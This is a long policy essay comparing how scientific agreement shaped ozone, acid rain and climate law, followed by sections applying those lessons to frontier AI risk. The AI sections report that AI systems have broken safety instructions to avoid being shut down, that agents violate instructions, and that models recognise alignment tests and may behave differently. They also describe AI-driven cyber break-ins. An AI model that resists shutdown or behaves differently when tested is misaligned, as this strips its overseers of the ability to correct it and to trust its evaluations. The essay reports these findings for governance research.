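The United States also used tradable allowances to phase out CFCs. The EPA gave them to producers and importers based on their business in 1986, then reduced the supply as the treaty and, later, Title VI required. Because the allowances limited the CFCs entering the market, the agency had to monitor a small number of companies instead of every leaking refrigerator.

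State regulators could make electric utilities pass the savings from free allowances on to customers, but nobody set the price of CFCs, so producers with free allowances could profit from the shortage. Congress responded by taxing ozone-depleting chemicals in the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1989, a year before it passed the Clean Air Act Amendments. The tax began in January 1990 at $1.37 a pound for CFC-11 and CFC-12 (about $3 a kilogram), roughly twice what the gases had cost in 1987. Chemicals that did less damage to ozone were generally taxed at a lower rate. The tax took some of the producers' windfall and made substitutes and recycling more competitive, but the supply of CFCs was shrinking at the same time, so it is hard to separate the tax's effects from those of the allowance system.

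## Why has stronger scientific agreement not always brought stronger law?

The Montreal Protocol and the 1990 acid rain law both succeeded, so they cannot show by themselves which condition mattered. Scientists broadly agreed on the chemistry in both cases, but that agreement could have been essential or irrelevant. Five candidate explanations, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and two laws cover at most two of those combinations. Sunstein, who compares the ozone treaty with the Kyoto climate treaty, warns that he has "only two data points". In a note to *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994) criticise a well-known book on acid rain in Britain and Germany because its explanations far outnumber its cases.

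Cases where scientists agreed but governments did less are a better test. They include climate change, Europe's sulfur treaties and the carbon trading bill that failed in the US Congress in 2010.

### Climate change: older science, weaker law

Scientists have studied carbon dioxide and the climate since the 19th century and have tracked the gas's concentration in the air since 1958. Research on the chemistry of stratospheric ozone began to grow rapidly only in the early 1970s, yet a binding treaty followed within about 15 years.

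Climate diplomacy began with the same two steps as ozone diplomacy. In 1992 governments signed a framework convention without numerical limits. In December 1997 they added the Kyoto Protocol, which required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, by 2008–2012. The American target was a 7% cut. The protocol set no limits for developing countries. The United States signed it in 1998 but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

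Before the Kyoto meeting, the Senate voted 95 to 0 to ask President Clinton not to accept limits that would seriously harm the economy, or that did not also bind developing countries within the same period. The Montreal Protocol would have failed the second condition, because it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

Sunstein attributes the different outcomes mainly to what the United States expected to gain and lose. The EPA had estimated the benefits of the ozone treaty at 170 times its costs. For Kyoto, he uses a model by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, with amounts in billions of 1990 dollars:

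| | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| United States, under Kyoto | 12 | 325 |
| United States, acting alone | 0 | 325 |
| Whole world, under Kyoto | 96 | 217–338 |

One model predicted that the Kyoto Protocol would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The predicted benefit was small because the treaty did not limit the fast-growing emissions of China and India and required only modest cuts from other countries.

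The costs were much less certain than the table suggests. In the same model, the American cost ranged from $91 billion with worldwide permit trading to $852 billion without effective trading. An early Clinton administration study estimated that higher energy bills would cost an average family $70 to $110 a year. An industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700. Sunstein considers that figure wildly inflated, but it received a great deal of publicity.

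He also argues that the countries that welcomed Kyoto were giving up less than it seemed. Russia only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they had already fallen to 70% of that. He says the same of Germany, where emissions had dropped by 10% after reunification and the treaty required a cut of 8%. But the European Union divided its target unevenly, and his own table gives Germany's share as a 21% cut, so the drop after reunification covered only about half of what Germany had to do.

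### Tame and wicked problems

Grundmann looks at the kind of problem governments faced, using a distinction that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber drew in 1973. A tame problem has a clear solution, and people can tell when they have solved it, as with a chess puzzle that asks for checkmate in five moves. A wicked problem, such as crime or poor education, has no agreed measure of success, and governments can manage it but never finish solving it.

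Ozone depletion was a tame problem by this definition. Governments could either wait or control the chemicals, and they could measure success by the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, whereas climate change involves energy, transport, housing and farming in every country. Grundmann lists twelve proposed responses to climate change, including nuclear power, carbon taxes, vegan diets and the abolition of capitalism. Many of them contradict one another, and more research cannot settle that kind of dispute.

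In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific panel, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2018 Grundmann counted this wide range among the reasons science had given policymakers so little guidance. The panel narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021, which allowed a partial test of this explanation. No treaty with binding national cuts followed.

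But the distinction is easier to apply in hindsight. In the 1980s CFCs had many uses, from cooling refrigerators to cleaning circuit boards, and electronics companies insisted they could not do without them. Ozone depletion became tamer as companies found substitutes. Grundmann suggests that governments could make climate change tamer too, by splitting it into smaller problems, such as cement or electricity, each with its own measure of success. His claim that developing countries played no role in the ozone treaty overlooks the bargaining that brought in China and India.

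The two explanations overlap, since cutting carbon is expensive largely because so many activities depend on it. But they lead to different advice. If Sunstein is right, a cheaper treaty that included developing countries could win American support. Grundmann thinks people should stop talking about "learning from Montreal" and look for practical steps one sector at a time.

### Did American politicians really weigh costs and benefits?

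*The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, one of two replies to Sunstein published in 2008, drew on Magraw's nearly ten years as a government official. He recalled no generally accepted cost-benefit analysis that had much influence on American climate policy. He also doubted that anyone could produce a meaningful one, because nobody knew how likely catastrophes such as a shutdown of the Gulf Stream were, or how to price lost cultures and ecosystems. Kyoto was meant as a first step. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries showed that they would cut their own emissions, so a cost-benefit estimate for Kyoto alone left out much of its purpose.

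Magraw offers other reasons for the American refusal. Congress was hostile to regulation, the Bush administration had close ties to the oil industry and distrusted treaties, and the Senate would not approve even the Law of the Sea convention, which industry, environmental groups and the security establishment supported. According to three people who were there, Bush told a member of his staff in 2001 that he would not sign Kyoto because it wouldn't be "cool".

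He also corrects a factual point. The Senate never rejected Kyoto, because neither Clinton nor Bush submitted it.

Most of these reasons concern the Bush years, so they cannot explain why the Senate, Democrats included, voted 95 to 0 for the resolution in 1997. One of the resolution's two objections was harm to the economy. This supports Sunstein's more modest claim that politicians roughly sensed that Kyoto was a bad deal, whether or not they had read any study. But that claim is hard to test, since senators may have expected high costs because the companies that stood to lose had told them so.

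The other reply, *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, came from Orszag and Dinan, two officials at the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's economic analysts. They agree that expected costs and benefits matter, but argue that global carbon trading would not win over the United States on the figures Sunstein uses. Trading would lower the total cost to the world. But to persuade China to join, other countries would have to give it enough allowances to cover its growth, which would leave fewer for the United States. American companies would then buy allowances from China, raising American costs. American benefits would stay about the same, because they depend on total emissions cuts, not on who makes them.

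The estimates of damage from 2.5°C of warming show how unequal those benefits were. India would lose 4.9% of its national income and Europe 2.8%, but the United States would lose 0.45% and China 0.22%, while Russia would gain slightly.

Orszag and Dinan think these figures understate the case for action because they treat a small chance of disaster as a modest, certain loss. For example, a 2% chance of losing a quarter of the world's income counts the same as a certain loss of 0.5%. People who buy fire insurance do not weigh risks this way. If governments saw emission cuts as insurance, the same science could justify a much stronger law.

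### Europe's sulfur treaties

Between 1972 and 1977, researchers confirmed that sulfur from Britain and continental Europe was acidifying Scandinavian lakes. In 1979 European and North American governments adopted a framework convention on cross-border air pollution. The Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 added binding limits. It required each member to cut its sulfur emissions to at least 30% below the 1980 level by 1993.

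Negotiators chose the 30% figure for purely political reasons, according to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's 1994 article. Britain's environment department was willing to sign, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. The United States also stayed out, during the long deadlock in Congress, while Canada joined. These governments had much the same evidence, so the evidence alone cannot explain their different choices.

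The Oslo Protocol of 1994 relied much more on science. Its negotiators worked from "critical loads", the amount of acid an ecosystem can absorb without damage. They used models to trace how each country's emissions affected sensitive areas and looked for the cheapest way to reduce the harm. They then set a separate emissions ceiling for each country for 2000, 2005 and 2010. Britain, Ireland, Greece and Poland, which had stayed out of the Helsinki Protocol, signed.

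That did not necessarily make Oslo more demanding. *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen, 2018) describes a study that compared Oslo's targets with a simulation in which every country followed its own interest. The targets were very close to the simulated results, which suggests that governments promised little more than they would have done anyway.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory predicts a country's position from how much the pollution harms it and how much cuts would cost it. Countries with high damage and low costs should push for strict rules, and those with low damage and high costs should resist. *National Self-interest* (2002), a later review by Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, reports that the predictions largely held for ozone, but for acid rain held only for the countries that pushed hardest. Another researcher applied the theory to climate change and placed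 11 of 24 countries in the correct group out of three, when random guessing would have placed about eight correctly.

A country's view of how much pollution was harming it could change quickly. West Germany, a major polluter, began to support sulfur controls in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests were suffering. In that case new evidence did change policy, because it showed that the country was also being harmed.

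### Did the Helsinki Protocol cut emissions?

Sulfur emissions in Europe have fallen by 80% or more since their peak, but researchers disagree about how much of the early decline to credit to Helsinki. Countries chose whether to join, and those whose emissions were already falling had the least to lose by joining. The main results are these:

| Study | Countries and years | Estimated effect of Helsinki |
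|---|---|---|
| Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005 | 19 in Europe, 1980–1994 | None detectable |
| Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007 draft | 30 in Europe, 1960–2002 | About 3% lower emissions each year |
| Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011 | 30 in Europe, 1960–2002 | Not significant |
| Isaksen, counting from 1980 | Worldwide data, 1970–2008 | 22% lower after ten years |
| Isaksen, counting from 1987 | Worldwide data, 1970–2008 | Small and not significant |

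Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, found that members had cut emissions substantially, but that the treaty had made no visible difference. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, first concluded that it had made a difference. In the published article (2011), they allowed each country's emissions to follow a separate curved trend over time and no longer found a significant effect.

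Isaksen argues that this adjustment hid the effect. Suppose a treaty causes a country's emissions to fall by 3% every year. If a model gives each country its own trend, that steady fall can be counted as part of the trend, and the treaty then appears to have had no effect. She instead compared each member with a weighted mix of non-members whose emissions had followed the same path before 1980, much as Dugoua did with patents for CFC substitutes. She left out Germany and the countries disrupted by the collapse of the Soviet bloc. In the published version (Isaksen 2020), she still concluded that members' emissions fell much more than the comparison countries would predict.

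Isaksen's result depends heavily on the 1980 starting date. Members' emissions were 23% below those of the comparison group after five years and 22% below after ten, so the whole gap had opened by 1985, the year governments signed the protocol. Isaksen suggests that countries acted early because they expected a treaty, and that those that knew 1980 would be the base year had a reason to start at once. But the pattern would look the same if, as she acknowledges is possible, countries joined because their emissions had already fallen. Her evidence that members diverged from the comparison group after 1980 is therefore stronger than her evidence that the 30% rule caused the divergence.

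### The carbon trading bill of 2009–2010

Emissions trading had helped win over the White House in 1990, and its supporters hoped it would also win support for limits on carbon. In 2003 Senators John McCain, a Republican, and Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, proposed a trading programme that would have capped greenhouse gas emissions at their 2000 level. The Senate rejected it 55 to 43. Two years later senators voted 53 to 44 for a resolution saying that Congress "should enact" mandatory, market-based limits, but the resolution had no legal force, so a senator could support it without deciding who would pay.

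The most serious attempt came after Barack Obama became president in 2009, when Democrats also controlled both chambers of Congress. The American Clean Energy and Security Act would have capped most of the country's greenhouse gas emissions and, as in 1990, given away most of the allowances at first. Some large companies, including DuPont, had called for a national cap on carbon. The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. Senate leaders could not find the 60 votes they needed to overcome a filibuster, and in July 2010 they gave up without holding a vote.

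The House passed the 1990 clean air bill, which covered much more than acid rain, by a far wider margin than the 2009 carbon cap bill. Both bills relied on emissions trading and free allowances. But the sulfur cap mainly affected power plants, many of which could switch to cheaper low-sulfur coal, while a carbon cap would have raised costs for almost everyone who used fossil fuels. A Republican president also wanted a law in 1990, whereas in 2009 most Republicans opposed one and the country was in a deep recession.

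### Comparing the cases

Scientists broadly agreed on the basic mechanism in every case below. The other entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Striking discovery | Affordable alternative | Industry | Trading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone hole | Expected within years | US producers in favour | Minor | Binding, later tightened |
| US acid rain bills, 1981–1988 | None | Yes | Mostly opposed | In few bills | No law |
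| Title IV, 1990 | None | Yes | Little support | Central | Binding cap |
| Helsinki Protocol, 1985 | Dying German forests | Yes | Divided | None | Binding, effect disputed |
| Kyoto in the US, 1997–2001 | None | No | Mostly opposed | Yes | Not ratified |
| US carbon bill, 2009–2010 | None | Partly | Divided | Central | Failed in the Senate |

Agreement on the mechanism was clearly not enough, since scientists agreed on it in all three American failures. The table has no case in which governments passed a strong law while scientists still disputed the mechanism, so we cannot tell from it whether agreement was necessary. Trading was not enough either, since the carbon bill included it and failed, and it was not necessary, since Helsinki's members adopted binding limits without it. Congress passed Title IV without a sudden discovery like the ozone hole and without much help from industry.

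In each row of the table that ends in binding limits, an affordable alternative was available or in sight. But most industrial countries other than the United States ratified Kyoto's binding limits without a cheap replacement for fossil fuels, although some of those limits required little new effort. Nor was an affordable alternative enough by itself. American power plants could have cut sulfur at a tolerable cost throughout the 1980s, but Congress did nothing. Cost is also hard to separate from other conditions. When alternatives are expensive, industry usually resists and more voters have to pay, so these cases cannot show whether the cost itself, industry resistance or the number of voters who pay is what stops a law.

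The failed acid rain bills and Title IV make the most informative comparison, because the country, the pollutant and most of the science stayed the same while political leadership and public opinion changed.

The six cases are also not independent tests. Climate negotiators used the ozone model of a framework treaty followed by a protocol, and the United States pressed for emissions trading at Kyoto seven years after adopting it for sulfur.

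## Is there comparable scientific agreement or alarming evidence about frontier AI?

Researchers broadly agree that people can use frontier AI to cause harm and that some already do. They disagree about how likely AI systems are to escape human control, and about how much damage misuse or loss of control could do. In the ozone, acid rain and climate cases, scientists had at least settled the basic mechanism before governments decided whether to act. For AI, the evidence on misuse differs so much from the evidence on loss of control that the two have to be assessed separately.

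*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines misuse as someone deliberately using an AI system to do harm, even though the system may work exactly as its makers designed it. In misalignment, the system pursues goals that people did not intend, even if everyone involved means well. The extreme outcome is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

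### How AI could cause harm

Cyberattacks show most clearly how AI can be misused. An AI model can search software for flaws and write code that exploits them. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN panel, reports that models later discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely by sending it two malformed packets of data. On a test that asks agents to reproduce known vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

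Defenders can also use AI to find software flaws. Developers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they began using advanced models. Chlorine in the stratosphere had no comparable benefit. Researchers agree that AI can find and exploit flaws, but Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

Biological weapons are a less certain case. AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The UN panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions about how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds novices back.

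Researchers have demonstrated parts of a possible route to a disastrous loss of control. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The UN panel finds growing evidence that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, already violate instructions, and that people lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous agents. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. But they used only evidence published before December 2025, so their judgement does not cover the much stronger models released since.

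Nobody has shown how the parts fit together or how likely each step is. Ozone scientists could measure how fast each step ran and use the results to forecast ozone loss. When the United Nations (2026) released its panel's report, the co-chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is a weaker claim than a forecast, though it may be a good reason for caution.

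### Harm already observed

Harm is easiest to attribute to AI when the AI's output is itself harmful. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to the UN panel. Criminals also use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. Bengio and colleagues describe these harms as well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or severe the harms are.

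Harm is harder to attribute to AI when AI is one influence among several, as acid rain was in the decline of forests. The UN panel links chatbots' tendency to agree with users to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. A few months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem. Both can be true, because a chatbot can encourage a vulnerable person's delusions even if there isn't enough data to measure the effect across millions of users.

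No one has observed a catastrophe from losing control of an AI system. Ozone negotiators in 1987 also had no confirmed ozone loss over populated latitudes, but they had a hole over Antarctica that everyone accepted was real.

### How large do researchers think the danger is?

Three recent surveys asked about this in different ways. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI venues for forecasts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a wider group about their concerns. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers.

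| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Median 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, mid-2024 | 4,260 | About 4% | 3% were most worried about existential risk |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 | Expert panel | More than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 risks |

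The answers behind the median in the first row varied widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that question. Half of them answered 5% or less, and a minority with much higher answers raised the average. The survey worded the question in several ways, and across these wordings 38 to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier version of the paper. Respondents agreed more about what to do, and most wanted more research on reducing the risks, though they were divided over whether AI should advance faster or slower.

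Supporters of strict rules sometimes present these answers as agreement about the danger itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe, and cites the 38% figure among its evidence. A minority that large shows that the worry is respectable, but it is not a consensus.

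The survey also has critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, one of about 20,000 people invited, declined to take part and objected to how the survey framed its questions. He later served as a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that the survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and note that the organisation behind it, AI Impacts, focuses on existential risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader defends the method and points out that its 15% response rate was well above the rival survey's 4%.

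Neither response rate is reassuring, because people with strong views may be more likely to reply. Self-selection can have a large effect. When organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience a similar question, the average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average.

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey; the 4,260 replies they analysed are 4.3% of those invited. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 10.6% named malicious use, 8.8% misinformation and 4% alignment and control problems. The team concludes that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, and 87% did think its benefits matched or outweighed its risks. But respondents were naming their greatest worry, not estimating probabilities. A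 researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry most about misinformation, so these answers do not contradict the earlier survey.

The most alarming numbers come from the Delphi study, in which Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assume that organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risks. The panel gave AI's dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Even with practical safeguards in place, the panel put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for each of the 24 risks.

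However, "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to something intangible, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. At $6 million per death, the value economists used for sulfur dioxide, a million deaths would be worth $6 trillion, 60 times the financial threshold. One expert may have pictured a pandemic and another an expensive computer failure, a problem Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Their top-rated category also combines misuse, misalignment and accidents, so its rating doesn't show which of these the experts feared most.

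The most useful figures on extinction are already old. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 survey to measure human opinion. It also reports how 241 AI models answered the same question, but their answers are not evidence about the risk itself.

### Two assessments and the 1985 model

AI now has international scientific assessments that resemble *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* in some ways. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, compared with about 150 for the ozone assessment. A team of over 30 writes it, and outside specialists, companies, campaign groups and an advisory panel review the drafts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members. China was among them, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based,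 was not. American agencies helped lead the ozone assessment.

The UN panel has more formal authority. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years, according to Minkara of the United Nations Information Center in Washington. Two are American and two are Chinese, and all members serve in a personal capacity. Their mandate excludes military AI. They describe their preliminary report of July 2026 as a "broad consensus", which no member has to endorse in every detail. Their first full report is due in 2027.

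The two bodies' conclusions are not fully independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, at least two other people worked on both, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the earlier report.

The AI assessments also differ from the ozone assessment in their procedures, and this difference matters more than their size. Because the ozone modellers all ran the same scenarios, they could trace a disagreement to its source and ask chemists to remeasure a doubtful reaction rate. The AI assessments review a mixture of experiments, incident reports, forecasts and theory. There is no shared model for estimating how many deaths a more capable AI system would cause, so experts who disagree about the total have no agreed calculation to correct.

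Evidence about frontier AI is also harder for outsiders to get. Anyone with the right instrument could measure ozone, but frontier AI models belong to companies. The UN panel finds that these companies largely design their own safety tests and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Some governments, including Britain's, do test models themselves.

Evidence about frontier AI also goes out of date faster. The 1985 assessment was still useful to negotiators two years later. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an update to their first report within the year. An assessment made at the pace of a treaty may therefore describe models that developers have already replaced.

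### What could play the part of the ozone hole?

A sudden shock can lead governments to take unusual proposals seriously, but rivals may still reject them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews historical work on the atomic bomb, whose spectacular effect led governments to discuss giving up national control of dangerous nuclear activities. The American version of this proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

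The ozone hole was measurable, unexpected and easy to picture, and it had political effects before scientists had confirmed its cause. Judged by the same properties, the recent AI candidates look weaker:

| Event | Measurable | Attributable | Unexpected | Easy to picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole | Yes | Only from late 1987 | Yes | Yes |
| AI break-ins to simulated networks | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
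| Rise in AI-assisted attacks | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| AI models' awareness of tests | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models took over its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted weakness, and both models did original security research to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

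The result is measurable, and the models clearly carried out the break-in. Their progress was strikingly fast, although earlier tests had suggested the same trend. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Nobody was hurt. The test shows what a criminal with an unrestricted model might do to a poorly monitored company, so it is evidence about misuse more than about loss of control.

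Some of the evidence comes from attacks on real victims. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. The daily rate therefore rose nearly eightfold or more.

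These figures count all reported breaches, whether or not AI caused them. Investigators suspect AI in many of the Japanese cases, but its use can be hard to confirm because developers have no record of what attackers do with open models they download and run privately. The British agency also found that the attacks used familiar methods, though they were faster, more persistent and cheaper to carry out, and said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. Experts had warned of such a rise for years. The rise could still become the most politically important of the three candidates if an attack shut down something the public depends on, such as a hospital or a power grid.

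The third candidate, awareness of tests, bears most directly on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Researchers can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions the possibility of a test, but they cannot be sure that the reasoning reveals everything that affects the model's behaviour.

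Test awareness matters mainly because it weakens other evidence. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result may not predict what it will do elsewhere. Ozone scientists had to deal with ageing satellites and misread instruments, but measuring the ozone did not change it. Test awareness is not itself a harm, and a graph of it would alarm few people outside the field.

The easiest AI harm to picture may be a death after long conversations with a chatbot, because the victim has a name and a family. The UN panel describes one such case, a 14-year-old boy whose mother testified before Congress. Public anger over such cases would more naturally lead to rules for chatbots and children than to limits on the most capable models.

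### Does disagreement rule out binding law?

The ozone record gives a strong reason not to wait for scientific agreement before regulating AI. Congress gave the EPA power over CFCs in 1977 without requiring proof of harm, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol while forecasts of ozone loss still varied widely. If politicians had waited for agreement on the size of the harm, CFCs would have kept accumulating for years. Bengio and colleagues describe the same "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but the damage may be done by the time the evidence is conclusive.

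Some governments and much of the public already accept that the danger is serious. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models show signs of escaping human constraints and that runaway progress could threaten human survival. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. About 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026). A September Quinnipiac poll found 73% at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*.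 This concern could make binding rules easier to pass, but it isn't scientific evidence of the danger.

The case against relying on the ozone precedent is that ozone scientists agreed on what to measure and disagreed only about its value. They could measure the cause in tonnes of CFCs and the effect in Dobson units of ozone, and known chemistry connected the two. A negotiator who doubted the forecast of a 7% loss still knew what a 7% loss meant and which gas to cut to reduce it.

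AI has measures of capability but no agreed measure of risk. The research group Epoch AI combines about 40 tests into a single index. Another group, METR, estimates the length of the software tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The UN panel cites an estimate that this length doubles every four to seven months. Neither group's figure measures how much harm will follow. A more capable model might cause less damage than a weaker one if its developer guards it well, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 had the same effect on ozone whoever released it.

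Lawmakers could limit something they can measure, even if its link to harm is loose, as European governments did when they agreed to cut sulfur emissions by 30%. But misuse and loss of control may need different measures. Safeguards that stop a model from helping criminals don't show that it will shut down when ordered, and a model that follows every order would still be dangerous if a criminal used it.

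## Does frontier AI have substitutes, and would its developers gain from binding rules?

Nothing can yet replace frontier AI the way HFC-134a replaced the CFC in car air conditioners. Developers can make a powerful model harder to misuse and still sell it to most customers, but this does little to prevent loss of control. Some developers could gain from rules that also bind their rivals, as DuPont did, though strict limits on AI would cost them far more than limits on CFCs cost DuPont.

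### What a substitute would have to do

A substitute has to provide most of the original's benefit with much less of the danger, at a cost users will accept. Chemists could keep a CFC's useful properties and remove the harmful one, because a refrigerant doesn't need chlorine to work.

In AI, the benefit and the danger often come from the same ability. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to the bank's engineers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Separating the benefit from the danger looks more feasible when the danger is loss of control, because a system might be able to answer questions without acting on its own.

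In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) cite the move from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent for their proposal. They want a single international institution to develop all of the most advanced AI, and member countries to ban everyone else from training models above a set amount of computation. The institution would work on safer designs and share the benefits among its members.

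The analogy with CFC substitutes is weak on timing. In 1986 DuPont expected producers to need only about five years to introduce substitutes. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that research on safer AI could be slow, and MAGIC, the institution they propose, would stop building if it could not prove its systems safe. Governments also left the search for CFC substitutes to competing companies and their customers, who found many solutions, whereas the MAGIC proposal relies on a single organisation.

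HFCs created a new problem because they warm the climate. Hausenloy and colleagues see a similar risk in their plan. If researchers found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model and the method leaked, other developers could use it to make the largest models more powerful.

### Narrow systems and systems that do not act

A narrow system does one kind of job, such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud. MAGIC would leave these systems alone. A fraud detector is unlikely to escape anyone's control, but a narrow system can still be dangerous if it works on a dangerous subject. For example, software that designs useful proteins might also help someone design harmful ones.

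General models have started to beat some specialised ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked several AI models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Its most capable general models, which it had not trained for the task, did better than models built specifically for proteins. This is a single test by a company with an interest in the result, but it suggests that people who gave up general models would sometimes lose performance as well as convenience.

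General and narrow models also work together. Claude Mythos 5, a general model, used specialised protein tools to match or beat skilled human operators at protein design. It also built a narrow model for recognising similar cells in different species, which outperformed a recently published model 100 times its size. If general models increasingly build the narrow ones, banning general models would slow progress in narrow ones too.

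Other researchers want to keep broad knowledge but remove the ability to act. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could in principle help with medicine or engineering. It could also check the plans of other AI systems before they act, though in that role it would be a safety device for AI agents rather than a substitute for them.

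This approach would give up the work that agents do. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe used Claude Fable 5 to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A system that only answered questions would leave people to carry out each step. Users could also undo the safety benefit by connecting the system to software that acts on its answers.

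Hausenloy and colleagues call this kind of loss a "safety tax". They mention two related designs, one that imitates human reasoning and one that separates a system's knowledge of the world from its planning and acting. In 2023 they conceded that there was little experimental evidence for safer designs, and that the ones they listed could not compete with ordinary models given more computing power.

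### One model, with and without safeguards

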